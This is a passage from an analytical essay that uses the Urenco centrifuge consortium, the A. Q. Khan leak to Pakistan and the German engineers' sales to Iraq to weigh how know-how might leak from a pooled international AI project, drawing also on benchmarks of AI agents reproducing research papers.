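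Even the strongest agents often fail to reproduce a paper fully. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks, mostly from fields outside machine learning, such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59 per cent of the credit on average but fully reproduced only 13 papers. Agents often set up and ran a simulation but then failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim. A simulation can run and produce plausible numbers while representing the wrong physical system, much as some of Collins's lasers looked right but did not work.

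People working with agents have had similar trouble. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes a challenge the company organised with a partner in 2026 to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266, about 12 per cent. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

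These failures do not measure how much insiders matter, because they can have other causes. Agents often stop early. In the test by Salunkhe and colleagues, failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of the computing time available. Some papers are also wrong, so even an insider could not reproduce their results.

### From small reproductions to frontier training

A successful small-scale reproduction shows that a method works outside the lab that invented it, and that capable outsiders can follow the description. It is much weaker evidence that they could run a frontier training programme, because it avoids most of the difficulties of one. The reproducers know that the method works and what result to expect, and TinyZero started from a model that Alibaba had trained at great expense.

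Newcomers can also learn from repeated mistakes when runs are small. A student who spoils a $30 run can try again the same afternoon, and after fifty attempts will have picked up much of the tacit knowledge that an insider could have supplied. A team whose run occupies thousands of chips for months can't learn that way. Experienced people should therefore be most valuable on large runs, where a failed attempt wastes the most money and time, but the published tests all used small runs. The largest tasks that Salunkhe and colleagues set allowed 96 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. The pooled project that Leicht proposes, with about 3 million chips, could do that much computing in roughly a tenth of a second.

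Even within that small range, success fell as the computing requirement rose. In the most demanding group, agents reproduced the result in 1 of 48 attempts. They used only about 6 per cent of the computing time allowed, so a shortage of chips did not cause the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers with larger experiments are more complicated to reproduce. But the group held only 12 papers, and the trend is not a reliable guide to results at frontier scale.

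### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would compare matched teams with and without people from frontier labs. A government could recruit twenty teams of engineers with similar records and give them all the same chips, data, coding agents and money. It would then add two people who have helped train a frontier model to each of ten teams chosen at random. The other ten teams would each get two equally able engineers who have trained large models elsewhere, since otherwise the test might only show that frontier labs hire good people. Every team would have to train a model from scratch to the same standard, and the organisers would record how long each team takes, how much computing it wastes and whether it finishes.

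Ten more teams could receive a frontier lab's internal documents but none of its former staff. If they did as well as the teams with former staff, the insiders' advantage would come mostly from secrets that can be written down. If they did no better than the teams with neither documents nor former staff, the advantage would come from the people themselves.

Nobody has done this, partly because former employees have signed confidentiality agreements and no lab would hand over its documents. Thirty runs at frontier scale would also cost more than any government would spend on an experiment, and runs small enough to afford might miss the problems that experienced people are hired to solve. A compromise might give each team a few hundred chips for a month and allow it only one full run, so that it could not start over after a mistake.

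## How Urenco's centrifuge know-how reached Pakistan

No experiment has followed know-how from a pooled project into a whole national programme, so the evidence has to come from history. In the best-known case, A. Q. Khan took know-how about gas centrifuges from Urenco to Pakistan by the outsider route. Urenco uses these spinning machines to enrich uranium, which can then fuel a power station or, at a much higher level of enrichment, a bomb.

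### Khan's years in the Netherlands

Khan moved from India to Pakistan as a teenager and went to Europe in 1961, where he took a degree at Delft and a doctorate at Leuven and married a Dutch woman. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam consultancy that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), Urenco's Dutch partner. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting. He had no official clearance for the plant, but he returned many times with his employers' consent.

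Albright gives a fuller account in *Peddling Peril*, drawing on a secret Dutch report from 1979. FDO had hired Khan to research metals, and his colleagues came to treat him as the materials expert for the whole Dutch project. They liked him, and he brought them presents from his holidays in Pakistan. His work also took him to several firms that made parts for Urenco.

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Late that year his employers, who had more German documents than they could read, asked him to translate some because he spoke German. He worked unsupervised for 16 days, with access to a temporary building at Almelo, known as the "brain box", that held many of the project's secret designs.

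That Christmas he met Bhutto in Karachi. In January 1975 he advised the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, whose head, Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), then recommended a secret centrifuge programme. A. Q. Khan returned to his job in Amsterdam. Over the following months he took home packets of drawings and, according to Albright, sent a stream of information to S. A. Butt, who worked from Pakistan's embassy in Belgium buying equipment for the programme. FDO also let Khan's wife translate classified reports into English at home, though she had no clearance.

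Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he was asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects. Suppliers gave the Dutch further grounds for suspicion in 1975. In August, Butt asked a manufacturer about electrical equipment that another firm had developed specially for Urenco, and UCN learned of the enquiry. That autumn, Butt's embassy ordered equipment from a French company, whose managers recognised it from a particular UCN report. UCN officials then overheard Khan asking suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel. In October, FDO moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December, supposedly on holiday, and resigned by letter in January. FDO replied with a testimonial that wished him well in his future career, "perhaps for the benefit of your country".

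Khan soon fell out with the commission, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory. Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left Amsterdam. By the mid-1980s it had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and it tested six devices in May 1998.

The know-how later spread from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to Laufer's chronology, Khan and his suppliers sold centrifuge parts to Iran from about 1989 to 1995, and centrifuges and parts to Libya from 1997 to 2003. Transfers to North Korea probably began around 1997, but their dates and contents are much less certain. Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

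### How the safeguards failed

Under the Treaty of Almelo, which set up Urenco, nobody from a fourth country, such as Khan, could work with the consortium's classified information unless all three governments agreed through a Joint Committee. According to the secret Dutch report, it was "highly unlikely" that even the Dutch economics ministry would have approved Khan. An application would therefore probably have been refused.

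FDO never applied for the committee's approval for Khan, in effect deciding for itself that the rule did not apply. It told security officials that he would only study metals, and that its own experts "estimated" he would see nothing secret enough to need approval. His supporters at the firm added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle. Nobody later checked whether he had applied for Dutch citizenship, or whether the estimate had proved correct once he started work.

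Sources conflict on what Khan's clearance allowed. Nonproarchive's *Part 1*, a summary of the British government's file on the affair, reports from one page that he could work with nothing above "restricted", a low level, and that he saw secret Urenco papers through a misunderstanding. It reports from a later page that the Dutch had cleared him to "secret", and that a security officer had to retire for failing to inform the Joint Committee. Nonproarchive's *Pages 189-196 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) describes the pages that include this later one as Foreign Office correspondence about a chronology for ministers, so officials were probably reconstructing events years afterwards. Albright's account supports the lower level, saying that a senior officer at the economics ministry cleared Khan only for low-level Dutch information, and for nothing from Britain or Germany. Khan may have had one clearance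 for Dutch work in general and a lower one for Urenco, but this is a guess. He should not have been translating the German documents under either version.

A proper clearance might not have helped much, because the people who vetted Khan were looking for signs that he might betray the state that trusted him, such as debts or work for a hostile government. The Dutch security service, the BVD, looked into Khan and found nothing suspicious. To judge proliferation risk, it would have had to ask whether his own country wanted the technology and could not easily get it elsewhere. Nonproarchive finds that officials assumed anyone with a clearance could safely see such technology, and that in the mid-1970s they may not have thought of Pakistan as a risk. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister who learned of the suspicions in 1975, later said he had not been thinking about proliferation. According to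 Albright, he worried that American and Japanese competitors would get Urenco's commercial secrets.

Officials also failed to review Khan's clearance, even though, by Laufer's account, Dutch intelligence was already watching him. A check in 1972 could not have taken account of India's 1974 nuclear test, which gave Khan a much stronger reason to help Pakistan. A pooled AI project could face the same difficulty if an engineer's government decides, three years after he joined, to build its own system.

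The Dutch then made matters worse. They opened no inquiry when Khan left and did not give Britain or West Germany the warning the treaty required, so Khan could keep visiting the Netherlands and buying from Urenco's suppliers. In June 1979 a British minister, Norman Lamont, answered questions in Parliament about allegations that a national of a fourth country had seen classified centrifuge information (Hansard 1979). Six months later the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. She replied that the Dutch had investigated how far their own officials understood what Khan was doing, but that she could not discuss a confidential report (Hansard 1980).

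Some British politicians thought the consortium had done nothing wrong. In a Commons exchange of December 1979, also in Hansard (1979), an MP named Whitney said that Khan had never worked for Urenco and that the Dutch authorities were to blame. Urenco had not formally employed Khan, but its contractors shared its know-how, so its security depended on the most careless of them. An AI project that hires outside firms to run its data centres or prepare its training data would have the same weakness.

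### What Pakistan got

Pakistan's most obvious gain was documents. Laufer reports that Khan left with copied blueprints. The Dutch broadcaster VPRO obtained a secret government report from July 1979, which concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges (*Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie*, 2005). Khan denied at the time that he had passed on the papers he took home.

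The 16 days Khan spent translating German designs may have mattered less than they seem to. Laufer says Pakistan adapted its first machine from a German design of the kind Khan had translated. But Albright says the commission chose a Dutch design because it was considerably easier to build, and used a German one only for the second generation. If Albright is right, most of what Pakistan needed at first was in the Dutch papers Khan handled in his regular job.

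Khan also took home contact details for nearly a hundred companies that supplied parts or materials, and he later described his contacts among manufacturers as "an invaluable asset to me". He believed that Pakistan's industry could not make the parts and that trying to would have taken so long that the project would have been abandoned early. Albright agrees that Pakistan's industry could not make them.

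Pakistan could therefore buy parts it could not make. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a declassified cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that a Dutch firm, Van Doorne's Transmissie, sold Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes without an export licence. The economics ministry said the firm had ignored spoken and written warnings to stop. The firm's manager replied that the tubes were a common product and that the firm had kept nothing secret. A ministry official conceded to the embassy that steel tubing did not normally need a licence, but said traders were supposed to consider possible nuclear uses and apply for one. A purchase like this lets the buyer benefit from the skill of foreign machinists without having to learn how to make a difficult part.

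Khan kept asking his former colleagues for help after he left. In January 1976 he asked Frits Veerman, a friend at FDO, to empty his filing cabinet on a Saturday and give the contents to his wife, who had come back to collect them. He also wanted the home address of a colleague who specialised in making centrifuge parts in large numbers. Veerman refused, but later learned that Khan had reached the man anyway. According to the British file, Khan also worked through intermediaries, and FDO staff received offers of trips to Pakistan. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a Dutch campaign group's collection of government papers, includes some of his letters to former colleagues. The request for a production expert suggests that Khan, who had seen the designs and knew the suppliers, still lacked the expertise to make centrifuges in large numbers.

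Khan's own skill is the hardest gain to measure. He had spent more than three years among people who built centrifuges, and he told a colleague on their commute that he could now make one himself. But metals are only one part of the work. The people in charge of other parts later competed with him for the credit, so neither side is likely to be fair about what the other contributed. The Arms Control Association quotes Feroz Khan's account that, in the days before the 1998 tests, A. Q. Khan's laboratory asked the commission for two bombs to test itself. A. Q. Khan also purportedly wrote to the prime minister to ridicule the commission's team.

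Only some of this was tacit knowledge. Anyone could have carried the blueprints or copied the list of company names, but Khan's judgement about materials and his sense of which supplier to trust with which part were tacit. His approaches to former colleagues worked much like the telephone calls between Collins's laser builders. Pakistan had all these things at once, so we cannot tell from its success whether the documents alone would have been enough.

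Libya is a better test of that, though still a poor one. From 1997 it bought assembled centrifuges, parts and eventually plans for a weapon from Khan's network, and it had far more money than Pakistan. Yet it gave up its programme in December 2003 without having got a full plant to work. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp names Libya as a state whose political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held it back. Libya's order was also incomplete, because a ship carrying parts for it had been intercepted two months before the programme ended. Still, after six years of buying, Libya had much of the hardware but no organisation that could make good use of it.

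The role of suppliers is the part of this history least comparable to a pooled AI project. Khan could choose among dozens of firms in several countries, many of them keen to sell and some unaware of what they were selling. An engineer who left an AI project would have no such choice of chip suppliers. His supplier contacts would be much less useful than Khan's, and more of his value would lie in what he could do himself.

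### What the inquiries and the courts decided

The Dutch government sent its report on the affair to parliament on 29 February 1980 and expressed deep regret, according to a statement by Thatcher in Hansard (1980). Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* ("Parliament gets heavily censored version of Khan report") quotes the report's finding that investigators could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or given it to a foreign power. They did think it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and that this had saved Pakistan considerable time in setting up a pilot plant.

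The secret papers indicated that Khan had also had access to the most modern machine of the day, but the edited public report given to members of parliament did not mention this. VPRO broke the story in January 2005, and on 22 December the ministries released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). The two versions are broadly consistent. The secret papers show that Khan could have taken almost anything at FDO, while the public report says that nobody could prove what he did take. That is unsurprising, because the government did not investigate until 1979.

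A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the conviction, without ruling on his guilt, because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken. The criminal file later disappeared. In a debate in the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, on 25 January 2006, one member complained that the justice minister could not say with certainty what had happened to the file. Another complained that the original summons had gone to the wrong address.

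Lubbers gave a more dramatic explanation in August 2005, when he told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. He said the Dutch backed off again at the CIA's request in the 1980s, when he was prime minister. If this is true, the safeguards did eventually detect Khan, but the Dutch and American governments chose to ignore the result.

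The evidence for Lubbers's claim that the CIA asked the Dutch to leave Khan free in 1975 is thin. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands that year told Albright that he had not heard Khan's name then and lacked the staff to follow him. Albright also says senior American officials were stunned to learn of Pakistan's centrifuge project in 1978. According to members who spoke in the 2006 debate, the justice minister had found no sign of American influence, though a missing criminal file weakens that finding. Laufer reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but places this in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lubbers was also the minister responsible in 1975, and had good reason to prefer a version in which Washington had made the decision. His remark that he had not been thinking about proliferation is hard to reconcile with a CIA request to leave a suspected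 nuclear spy free. The claim about the 1980s is somewhat more believable, since Albright accepts that by then the CIA was letting Khan operate to gather information.

The sources also disagree about when Khan began to spy. In the British file, Nonproarchive found no sign that he had taken the job to steal technology, and no grounds to think he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. The Dutch investigators likewise thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him, but Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him soon after he joined FDO. Two pieces of evidence suggest that he may have started before 1975, though neither proves that he was spying. One is Khan's curiosity, which according to Laufer first drew the attention of Dutch intelligence. The other is that in 1974 a UCN employee visiting suppliers in Germany and Switzerland learned that Khan had been making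 enquiries there too. The employee assumed that FDO had its own centrifuge project and thought no more about it.

Khan most likely arrived in 1972 as an ordinary engineer and decided to spy only after India's nuclear test in 1974. That would make him harder to guard against than a planted spy, because he would have had no plan for an investigator to discover when he arrived.

### Whether Pakistan needed Khan

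Pakistan's motive for building a bomb did not come from Urenco. Bhutto had begun pursuing one before Khan's letter arrived, and the commission was already trying to buy a French plant that would have given it plutonium, the other main bomb material. Pakistani accounts that favour the commission date its first enrichment study to November 1974, a month before Khan met Bhutto. But Khan had written in September, so the date does not show who thought of centrifuges first. It is harder to say whether Pakistan could have built them without him.

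Kemp (2014) makes the strongest case that a country could build centrifuges without know-how from abroad. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp, who had advised the US State Department on proliferation, argues that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. His research team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

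Fourteen of the countries acquired centrifuges with what Kemp calls "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Italy and Sweden developed the technology independently, and neither went on to build a weapon. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that by the 1960s the job needed a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about controlling technology and more about why states want weapons. On this view, Pakistan would soon have worked out for itself what Khan brought it.

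Kemp's evidence is weaker for Pakistan in 1975 than for a developing country today. He says technology was once a real barrier that faded slowly during the 1970s and 1980s, when Pakistan was building its centrifuge programme. Italy and Sweden also had much stronger industries than Pakistan. A few working centrifuges fall far short of an enrichment plant, and programme directors tend to say they managed without help. Pakistan's government, for example, maintained that Khan had used only general information.

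In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic response to Kemp, Peter Jenkins calls the article well researched but doubts it will end the argument, noting that Americans have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons. Kemp's emphasis on organisation also implies that people like Khan could still matter. If the hard part is running a research and development programme, as he says, then someone who has watched one from the inside is valuable. Hymans's account of Yugoslavia, where a programme with trained scientists and foreign reactors failed under bad management, also suggests that organisational experience matters.

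Before Khan reached Amsterdam, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for a few weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that this later happened with Pakistan. The Dutch inquiry's finding that Pakistan saved "considerable" time fits that prediction well.

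Khan probably sped up an enrichment programme that Pakistan could have built without him. He may have saved it several years, but nobody has a good way to estimate the number. Those years could have mattered a great deal. In 1978 the United States persuaded France to cancel the plutonium plant, and by 1979 several governments were watching Pakistan's purchases. Had Pakistan still been looking for its first suppliers then, it would have found fewer firms free to sell.

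Khan's help would also have been less useful ten years later, if Kemp is right that centrifuges were getting easier to build anyway. Know-how from a pooled AI project should lose value too, probably faster, since outsiders reproduced the basic effect of DeepSeek's method within days of its publication.

What would have happened without Urenco is a separate question from what would have happened without Khan. The Netherlands might well have pursued centrifuges alone, though Albright notes that none of the partners could afford commercial plants by itself. Khan could then have taken the same job at FDO and gone home with Dutch designs, which on Albright's account are what Pakistan built first. He would have had no German documents to translate and probably fewer suppliers to visit. But a purely Dutch project would also have had no Joint Committee, so two other governments would not have had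 to approve him. Pooling therefore gave Khan more technology to take, but it also gave the partners another chance to stop him, which they missed partly because of FDO.

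## What Urenco's member states did with their shared know-how

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands all stayed in Urenco, though each could have left and enriched uranium alone using what its engineers had learned there. But each already had a centrifuge programme when it signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, so their staying is weaker evidence about states that join a project because they can't yet build the technology.

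### Three programmes with a common source

All three programmes owed something to the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe. The Soviet Union took him prisoner after the Second World War and put him to work at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where he led the centrifuge experiments, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. The Soviets released him in 1956 but did not let him take any notes or reports. "I had it in my head," he said in a newspaper profile, reprinted as Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*.

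At a conference in Amsterdam in April 1957, Zippe found that Western researchers were far behind his Soviet team. He spent two hours explaining the Soviet approach to Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, and within days the Dutch had adopted it. Zippe also worked with a German company, Degussa. In 1958 US officials hired him to reproduce his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, according to the National Security Archive, and by 1960 he had produced strong evidence of the centrifuge's potential. Britain got the know-how less directly. Its officials regarded their centrifuge as a national design that built on Zippe's unclassified work, according to *More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012).

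Zippe's career shows unusually clearly that one person can carry a technology across borders without technical documents. But his listeners were well prepared. Kistemaker had already enriched uranium by another method, and Jesse Beams, Zippe's host in Virginia, had worked on centrifuges since the 1930s.

In April 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission rated West Germany's centrifuge programme the most extensive in the world (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). Two months earlier, a contractor had estimated that an industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would need about five years to start making highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. American officials asked their allies to keep further work secret, and by 1961 the American, British, Dutch and West German governments had informally agreed to do so. The commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted secrecy would work but thought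 it "worth trying".

By the late 1960s, each of the three European states had its own organisation working on centrifuges. The British technology minister, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, told Parliament in March 1969 that research was already under way at Capenhurst (Hansard, 1969).

| State | Centrifuge work before the treaty | Partner company in Urenco | Later Urenco plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Atomic Energy Authority research at Capenhurst | British Nuclear Fuels | Capenhurst |
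| West Germany | Wartime and university research, then a state company at Jülich from 1964 | Uranit | Gronau |
| Netherlands | Kistemaker's research from the 1950s | UCN | Almelo |

Britain had political as well as financial reasons to pool its work. In *Spinning into Europe* (2002), the historians Susanna Schrafstetter and Stephen Twigge argue that Harold Wilson's government used the centrifuge in its campaign to join the Common Market. The government restricted the partnership to the Dutch and West Germans partly to weaken France's leading role in Europe.

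The United States then objected that the British design might contain American secrets, because the two countries had exchanged centrifuge information for years. It threatened to end the exchanges unless it could check the design, and eventually accepted the British design. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, finds that British and American engineers had developed their know-how together in face-to-face meetings, which made it hard to tell which country had contributed what. A state that left a pooled project could have the same dispute with its former partners, and would find it just as hard to prove that its design was its own.

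### The terms of the treaty

Under the *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (UK government, 1971), each government gave Urenco's joint companies a free licence to use the centrifuge know-how it already had. The governments still owned that know-how, but the joint companies owned whatever the joint research produced. A panel with one member from each state was to judge how much each state had contributed to the first joint plant's design, and the joint companies would pay royalties accordingly. The royalties gave members a reason to contribute their best work, which theorists of learning alliances would expect them to hold back. In February 1972, a British minister said the pooling had gone smoothly since the previous September (Hansard, 1972).

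The treaty barred members from using centrifuges commercially outside the consortium. A member that wanted to start new research for commercial purposes had to offer it to the joint companies first. The companies had four months to accept. If they declined and the member went ahead, it had to offer the results to the companies before using them itself. A member could use information from its partners only for the joint work, unless they agreed otherwise.

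These rules restrained a member that wanted its own programme, but the treaty also gave members less reason to want one. The joint companies had to do their best to fill every order from customers in the member states, even if that meant building more capacity. If the member concerned, or a body on its territory, covered any shortfall in funding, the companies had to fill the order. A government worried about fuel for its power stations could therefore expand the shared project instead of starting its own.

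All three governments promised that nobody would use the consortium's know-how to help any state without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to acquire them. The joint companies were not allowed to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

The three governments shared secrets, but each was responsible for protecting classified material on its own territory, to at least a minimum standard all three had agreed. Each had to report any loss without delay. Only the state where a leak occurred could investigate and prosecute it. In Khan's case, Britain and West Germany could have sent evidence to a Dutch prosecutor but could not have brought charges themselves.

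The treaty took effect in July 1971, and after ten years any member could leave on a year's notice. The duties to protect secrets, use the technology peacefully and accept inspections would continue until the parties agreed on replacements, but the ban on commercial competition would end. A member could thus have learned from its partners for eleven years and then competed with them, although it would first have had to negotiate the terms of its departure.

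### Why the members stayed

All three states ratified the treaty in 1971, and none has withdrawn, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*). Hibbs and Rengifo's *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (2013) reports that each had an enrichment plant on its own soil and a third of the ownership, through its government or its companies. Each also had a veto on the Joint Committee, through which the governments supervised Urenco. By 2012 the company had nearly 30 per cent of the world market. If the consortium had collapsed, each state would still have had a plant and people who knew how to run it, so its ability to enrich uranium on its own had almost certainly grown since 1970.

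Urenco's terms help explain why none of the three states used that ability, but the states had other reasons too. West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and in 1960 worried that even keeping centrifuge research secret would suggest a military programme. Britain already had the bomb and an older way of enriching uranium for it. None of the three could afford a commercial plant by itself, as noted in the account of Khan.

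West Germany would probably have continued its own programme without Urenco, given how far ahead it was in 1960. It is less clear that the Dutch would have, since they had the know-how but a smaller economy. If so, Urenco absorbed at least one national programme and seeded none. But a pooled AI project would have to turn some of its members from beginners into experts, which Urenco did not have to do.

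### German engineers and Iraq

West Germany stayed in the consortium, but a few German engineers sold Urenco's know-how. In the late 1980s Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl Heinz Schaab helped Iraq develop centrifuges. All three had worked at MAN New Technology, a Munich company that made centrifuges for Urenco. The fullest account is *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, published on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. According to the site, Busse had run centrifuge manufacturing at MAN, and Zippe said he had recruited Busse to the German programme.

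In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, Schaab (2001) recalls that he joined MAN in September 1970 and left in April 1982 because he was unhappy there. Early in 1989 Stemmler told him about a centrifuge research project at the University of Baghdad. Schaab later sold documents for an advanced Urenco machine to Iraq, which still found his skills and papers worth buying seven years after he left MAN.

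A German court convicted Schaab in 1993 of illegally exporting centrifuge parts, which counted as a minor offence. The authorities did not know how much more he had done until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, a senior Iraqi official, defected and Iraq decided to reveal much of its weapons programme. Schaab fled to Brazil in July 1996 and spent 15 months in jail there before its supreme court refused to extradite him in March 1998. He went home voluntarily, and prosecutors charged him with treason in February 1999. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years. The court gave him triple credit for his time in the Brazilian jail, so he was released, though he had to pay 80,000 marks in fines and fees. Stemmler and Busse died before Kamel defected and were never charged.

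The prosecutors had trouble because most of the documents individually carried only the lowest secrecy marking or none, but they persuaded the court that the collection as a whole deserved a higher classification. German law was also designed for traditional spies, while Schaab had acted for money and did not want to harm his country. His lawyer, Michael Rietz, said most German prosecutions over exports of this kind ended in dismissal, according to ISIS's *German companies deliveries to areas of tension*.

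The court found that the documents had considerable technical value for Iraq, but did not contain enough knowledge on their own to develop and make a centrifuge. Iraq also had the engineers' advice, and it tested single machines for months in 1990. Inspectors believed that by early 1991 Iraq's team was close to being able to build and run one with confidence. The allied bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work, so nobody knows how quickly Iraq would have built a working plant.

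Iraq never belonged to Urenco, so this know-how leaked to an outsider, and nothing suggests that the German government wanted that. But the government was careless. Its export controls were so weak in the late 1980s that the engineers could easily lie about what they were selling, and an official investigation that began in 1989 did little to discourage them. Some of the engineers told themselves that the government knew and did not mind.

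The Dutch had tightened their security after Khan, but West Germany had not learned from the case. In the 1990s Urenco investigated its security and found no sign that its own staff had passed anything on, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It then sharply reduced what contractors and consultants could see.

### A separate company for the technology

For three decades Urenco both designed the centrifuges and ran the plants that used them. It began to supply foreign plants under special treaties. The first treaty, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), dates from 1992 and provided for a plant in the United States for peaceful purposes only. Urenco opened it in New Mexico in 2010.

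France prompted the larger change because its state-controlled nuclear company, Areva, needed to replace an ageing plant whose older process used a great deal of electricity. According to a French Assemblée nationale document, the Treaty of Almelo barred any transfer of Urenco's technology without a special agreement, so Areva could get access only if the French government reached one with the three member states. In 2003 Areva agreed to buy half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which would take over all of Urenco's centrifuge know-how. The four governments signed that agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff, in July 2005, and it took effect a year later.

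ETC now designs and makes the centrifuges, and Urenco and Areva buy them. The two companies own ETC equally but compete to sell enriched uranium. Under the *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, published by the UK government in 2007, owning shares in ETC gives nobody a right to its secrets. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC and must make its decisions unanimously.

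This black box arrangement applies to every plant operator, including Urenco, whose members developed the technology. In practice, operators have some access to the technology in a few areas, which Hibbs and Rengifo call "gray" areas.

| People | Access to ETC's classified know-how |
|---|---|
| ETC's own designers | Yes, with clearance and a need to know |
| Staff who run enrichment plants | In principle none |
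| Workers who assemble the machines on site | A limited part |
| Nuclear safety regulators | A limited part |
| Nationals of any other country | Nothing marked confidential or above, unless all four governments agree |

Security was only one reason for the split. Urenco and Areva wanted to share the cost of developing centrifuges, and the European Commission required them to keep their commercial data from ETC's managers so that the two companies would keep competing. Some of the protection for the know-how was therefore a side effect of competition law.

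### Whether France would have built its own

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, was developing an alternative to centrifuges, a laser enrichment process called SILVA. Early in 2000 it asked three outside experts to compare the two. They reported in July that centrifuges would be cheaper, less risky and quicker to bring into industrial use, according to the CPDP, the commission that ran the public debate on France's new plant. The CEA and the fuel company Cogema, later part of Areva, decided to end the laser programme once they had proved the process scientifically feasible, and to look for a partner that already had centrifuges. By 2003 the laser process had worked only in the laboratory, according to Energethique's *Fiche ACD 05 Enrichissement uranium*, an account by retired CEA staff.

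The partnership with Urenco therefore replaced a French laser programme. It probably also prevented a French centrifuge programme, although that is harder to show. France needed a new plant, its experts had recommended centrifuges, and it had the money and the nuclear engineers to develop them. If Urenco's members had refused to share, France might well have tried to build its own centrifuges or gone back to the laser. France sought a partner to save time, which suggests that it had no centrifuge of its own nearly ready.

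The Treaty of Cardiff also made a later French programme less likely. France promised not to support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless it had first offered ETC the work and ETC had declined. Areva accepted the same limit. The treaty runs for 30 years and then renews for ten years at a time unless a member gives notice, so France cannot easily use ETC to learn the technology and then leave after a few years.

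France nevertheless has a plant on its own soil, Georges Besse II, which opened at the end of 2010 and reached full capacity at the end of 2016, according to *Managing the facilities life cycle* by Orano, Areva's successor. Sources disagree about whether France has the technology. A Sénat report on the treaty described Areva as acquiring it. The anti-nuclear campaigners Sortir du nucléaire (2009) replied that France was renting it from Urenco at great expense, and that ETC existed to hide this. "Renting" is not quite right, because Areva owned half of ETC, which held the know-how, but Areva's plant operators could not see inside the machines they ran. France controls its supply of enriched uranium but depends on ETC for new centrifuges.

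### The 2013 sale

In 2013 all of Urenco's owners were ready to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON, which shared the German third, had lost interest in the business as Germany gave up nuclear power. The Dutch government had wanted to keep its share on security grounds, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell. It wanted the three governments to be able to veto new shareholders, take away their votes and dismiss directors who created a proliferation risk. Would-be buyers and officials in the other two countries warned that nobody would want shares on those terms.

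Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to endanger the know-how. ETC held the secrets, governments, not shareholders, controlled access to them, and any one government could block a change. One European expert told them that if a shareholder pushed for a dangerous decision, "the Netherlands would say no". Private shareholders in Germany had never challenged the governments' authority over secrets.

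The argument is sound about formal rights, but those rights protect the know-how only if officials use them. The Dutch had the right to keep Khan out and did not use it. A government that no longer owns part of a company also has less reason to watch it closely. Hibbs and Rengifo seem to have had a similar worry, since they urged the three governments to sign a new agreement spelling out their duties if outsiders bought in.

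### The people inside the black box

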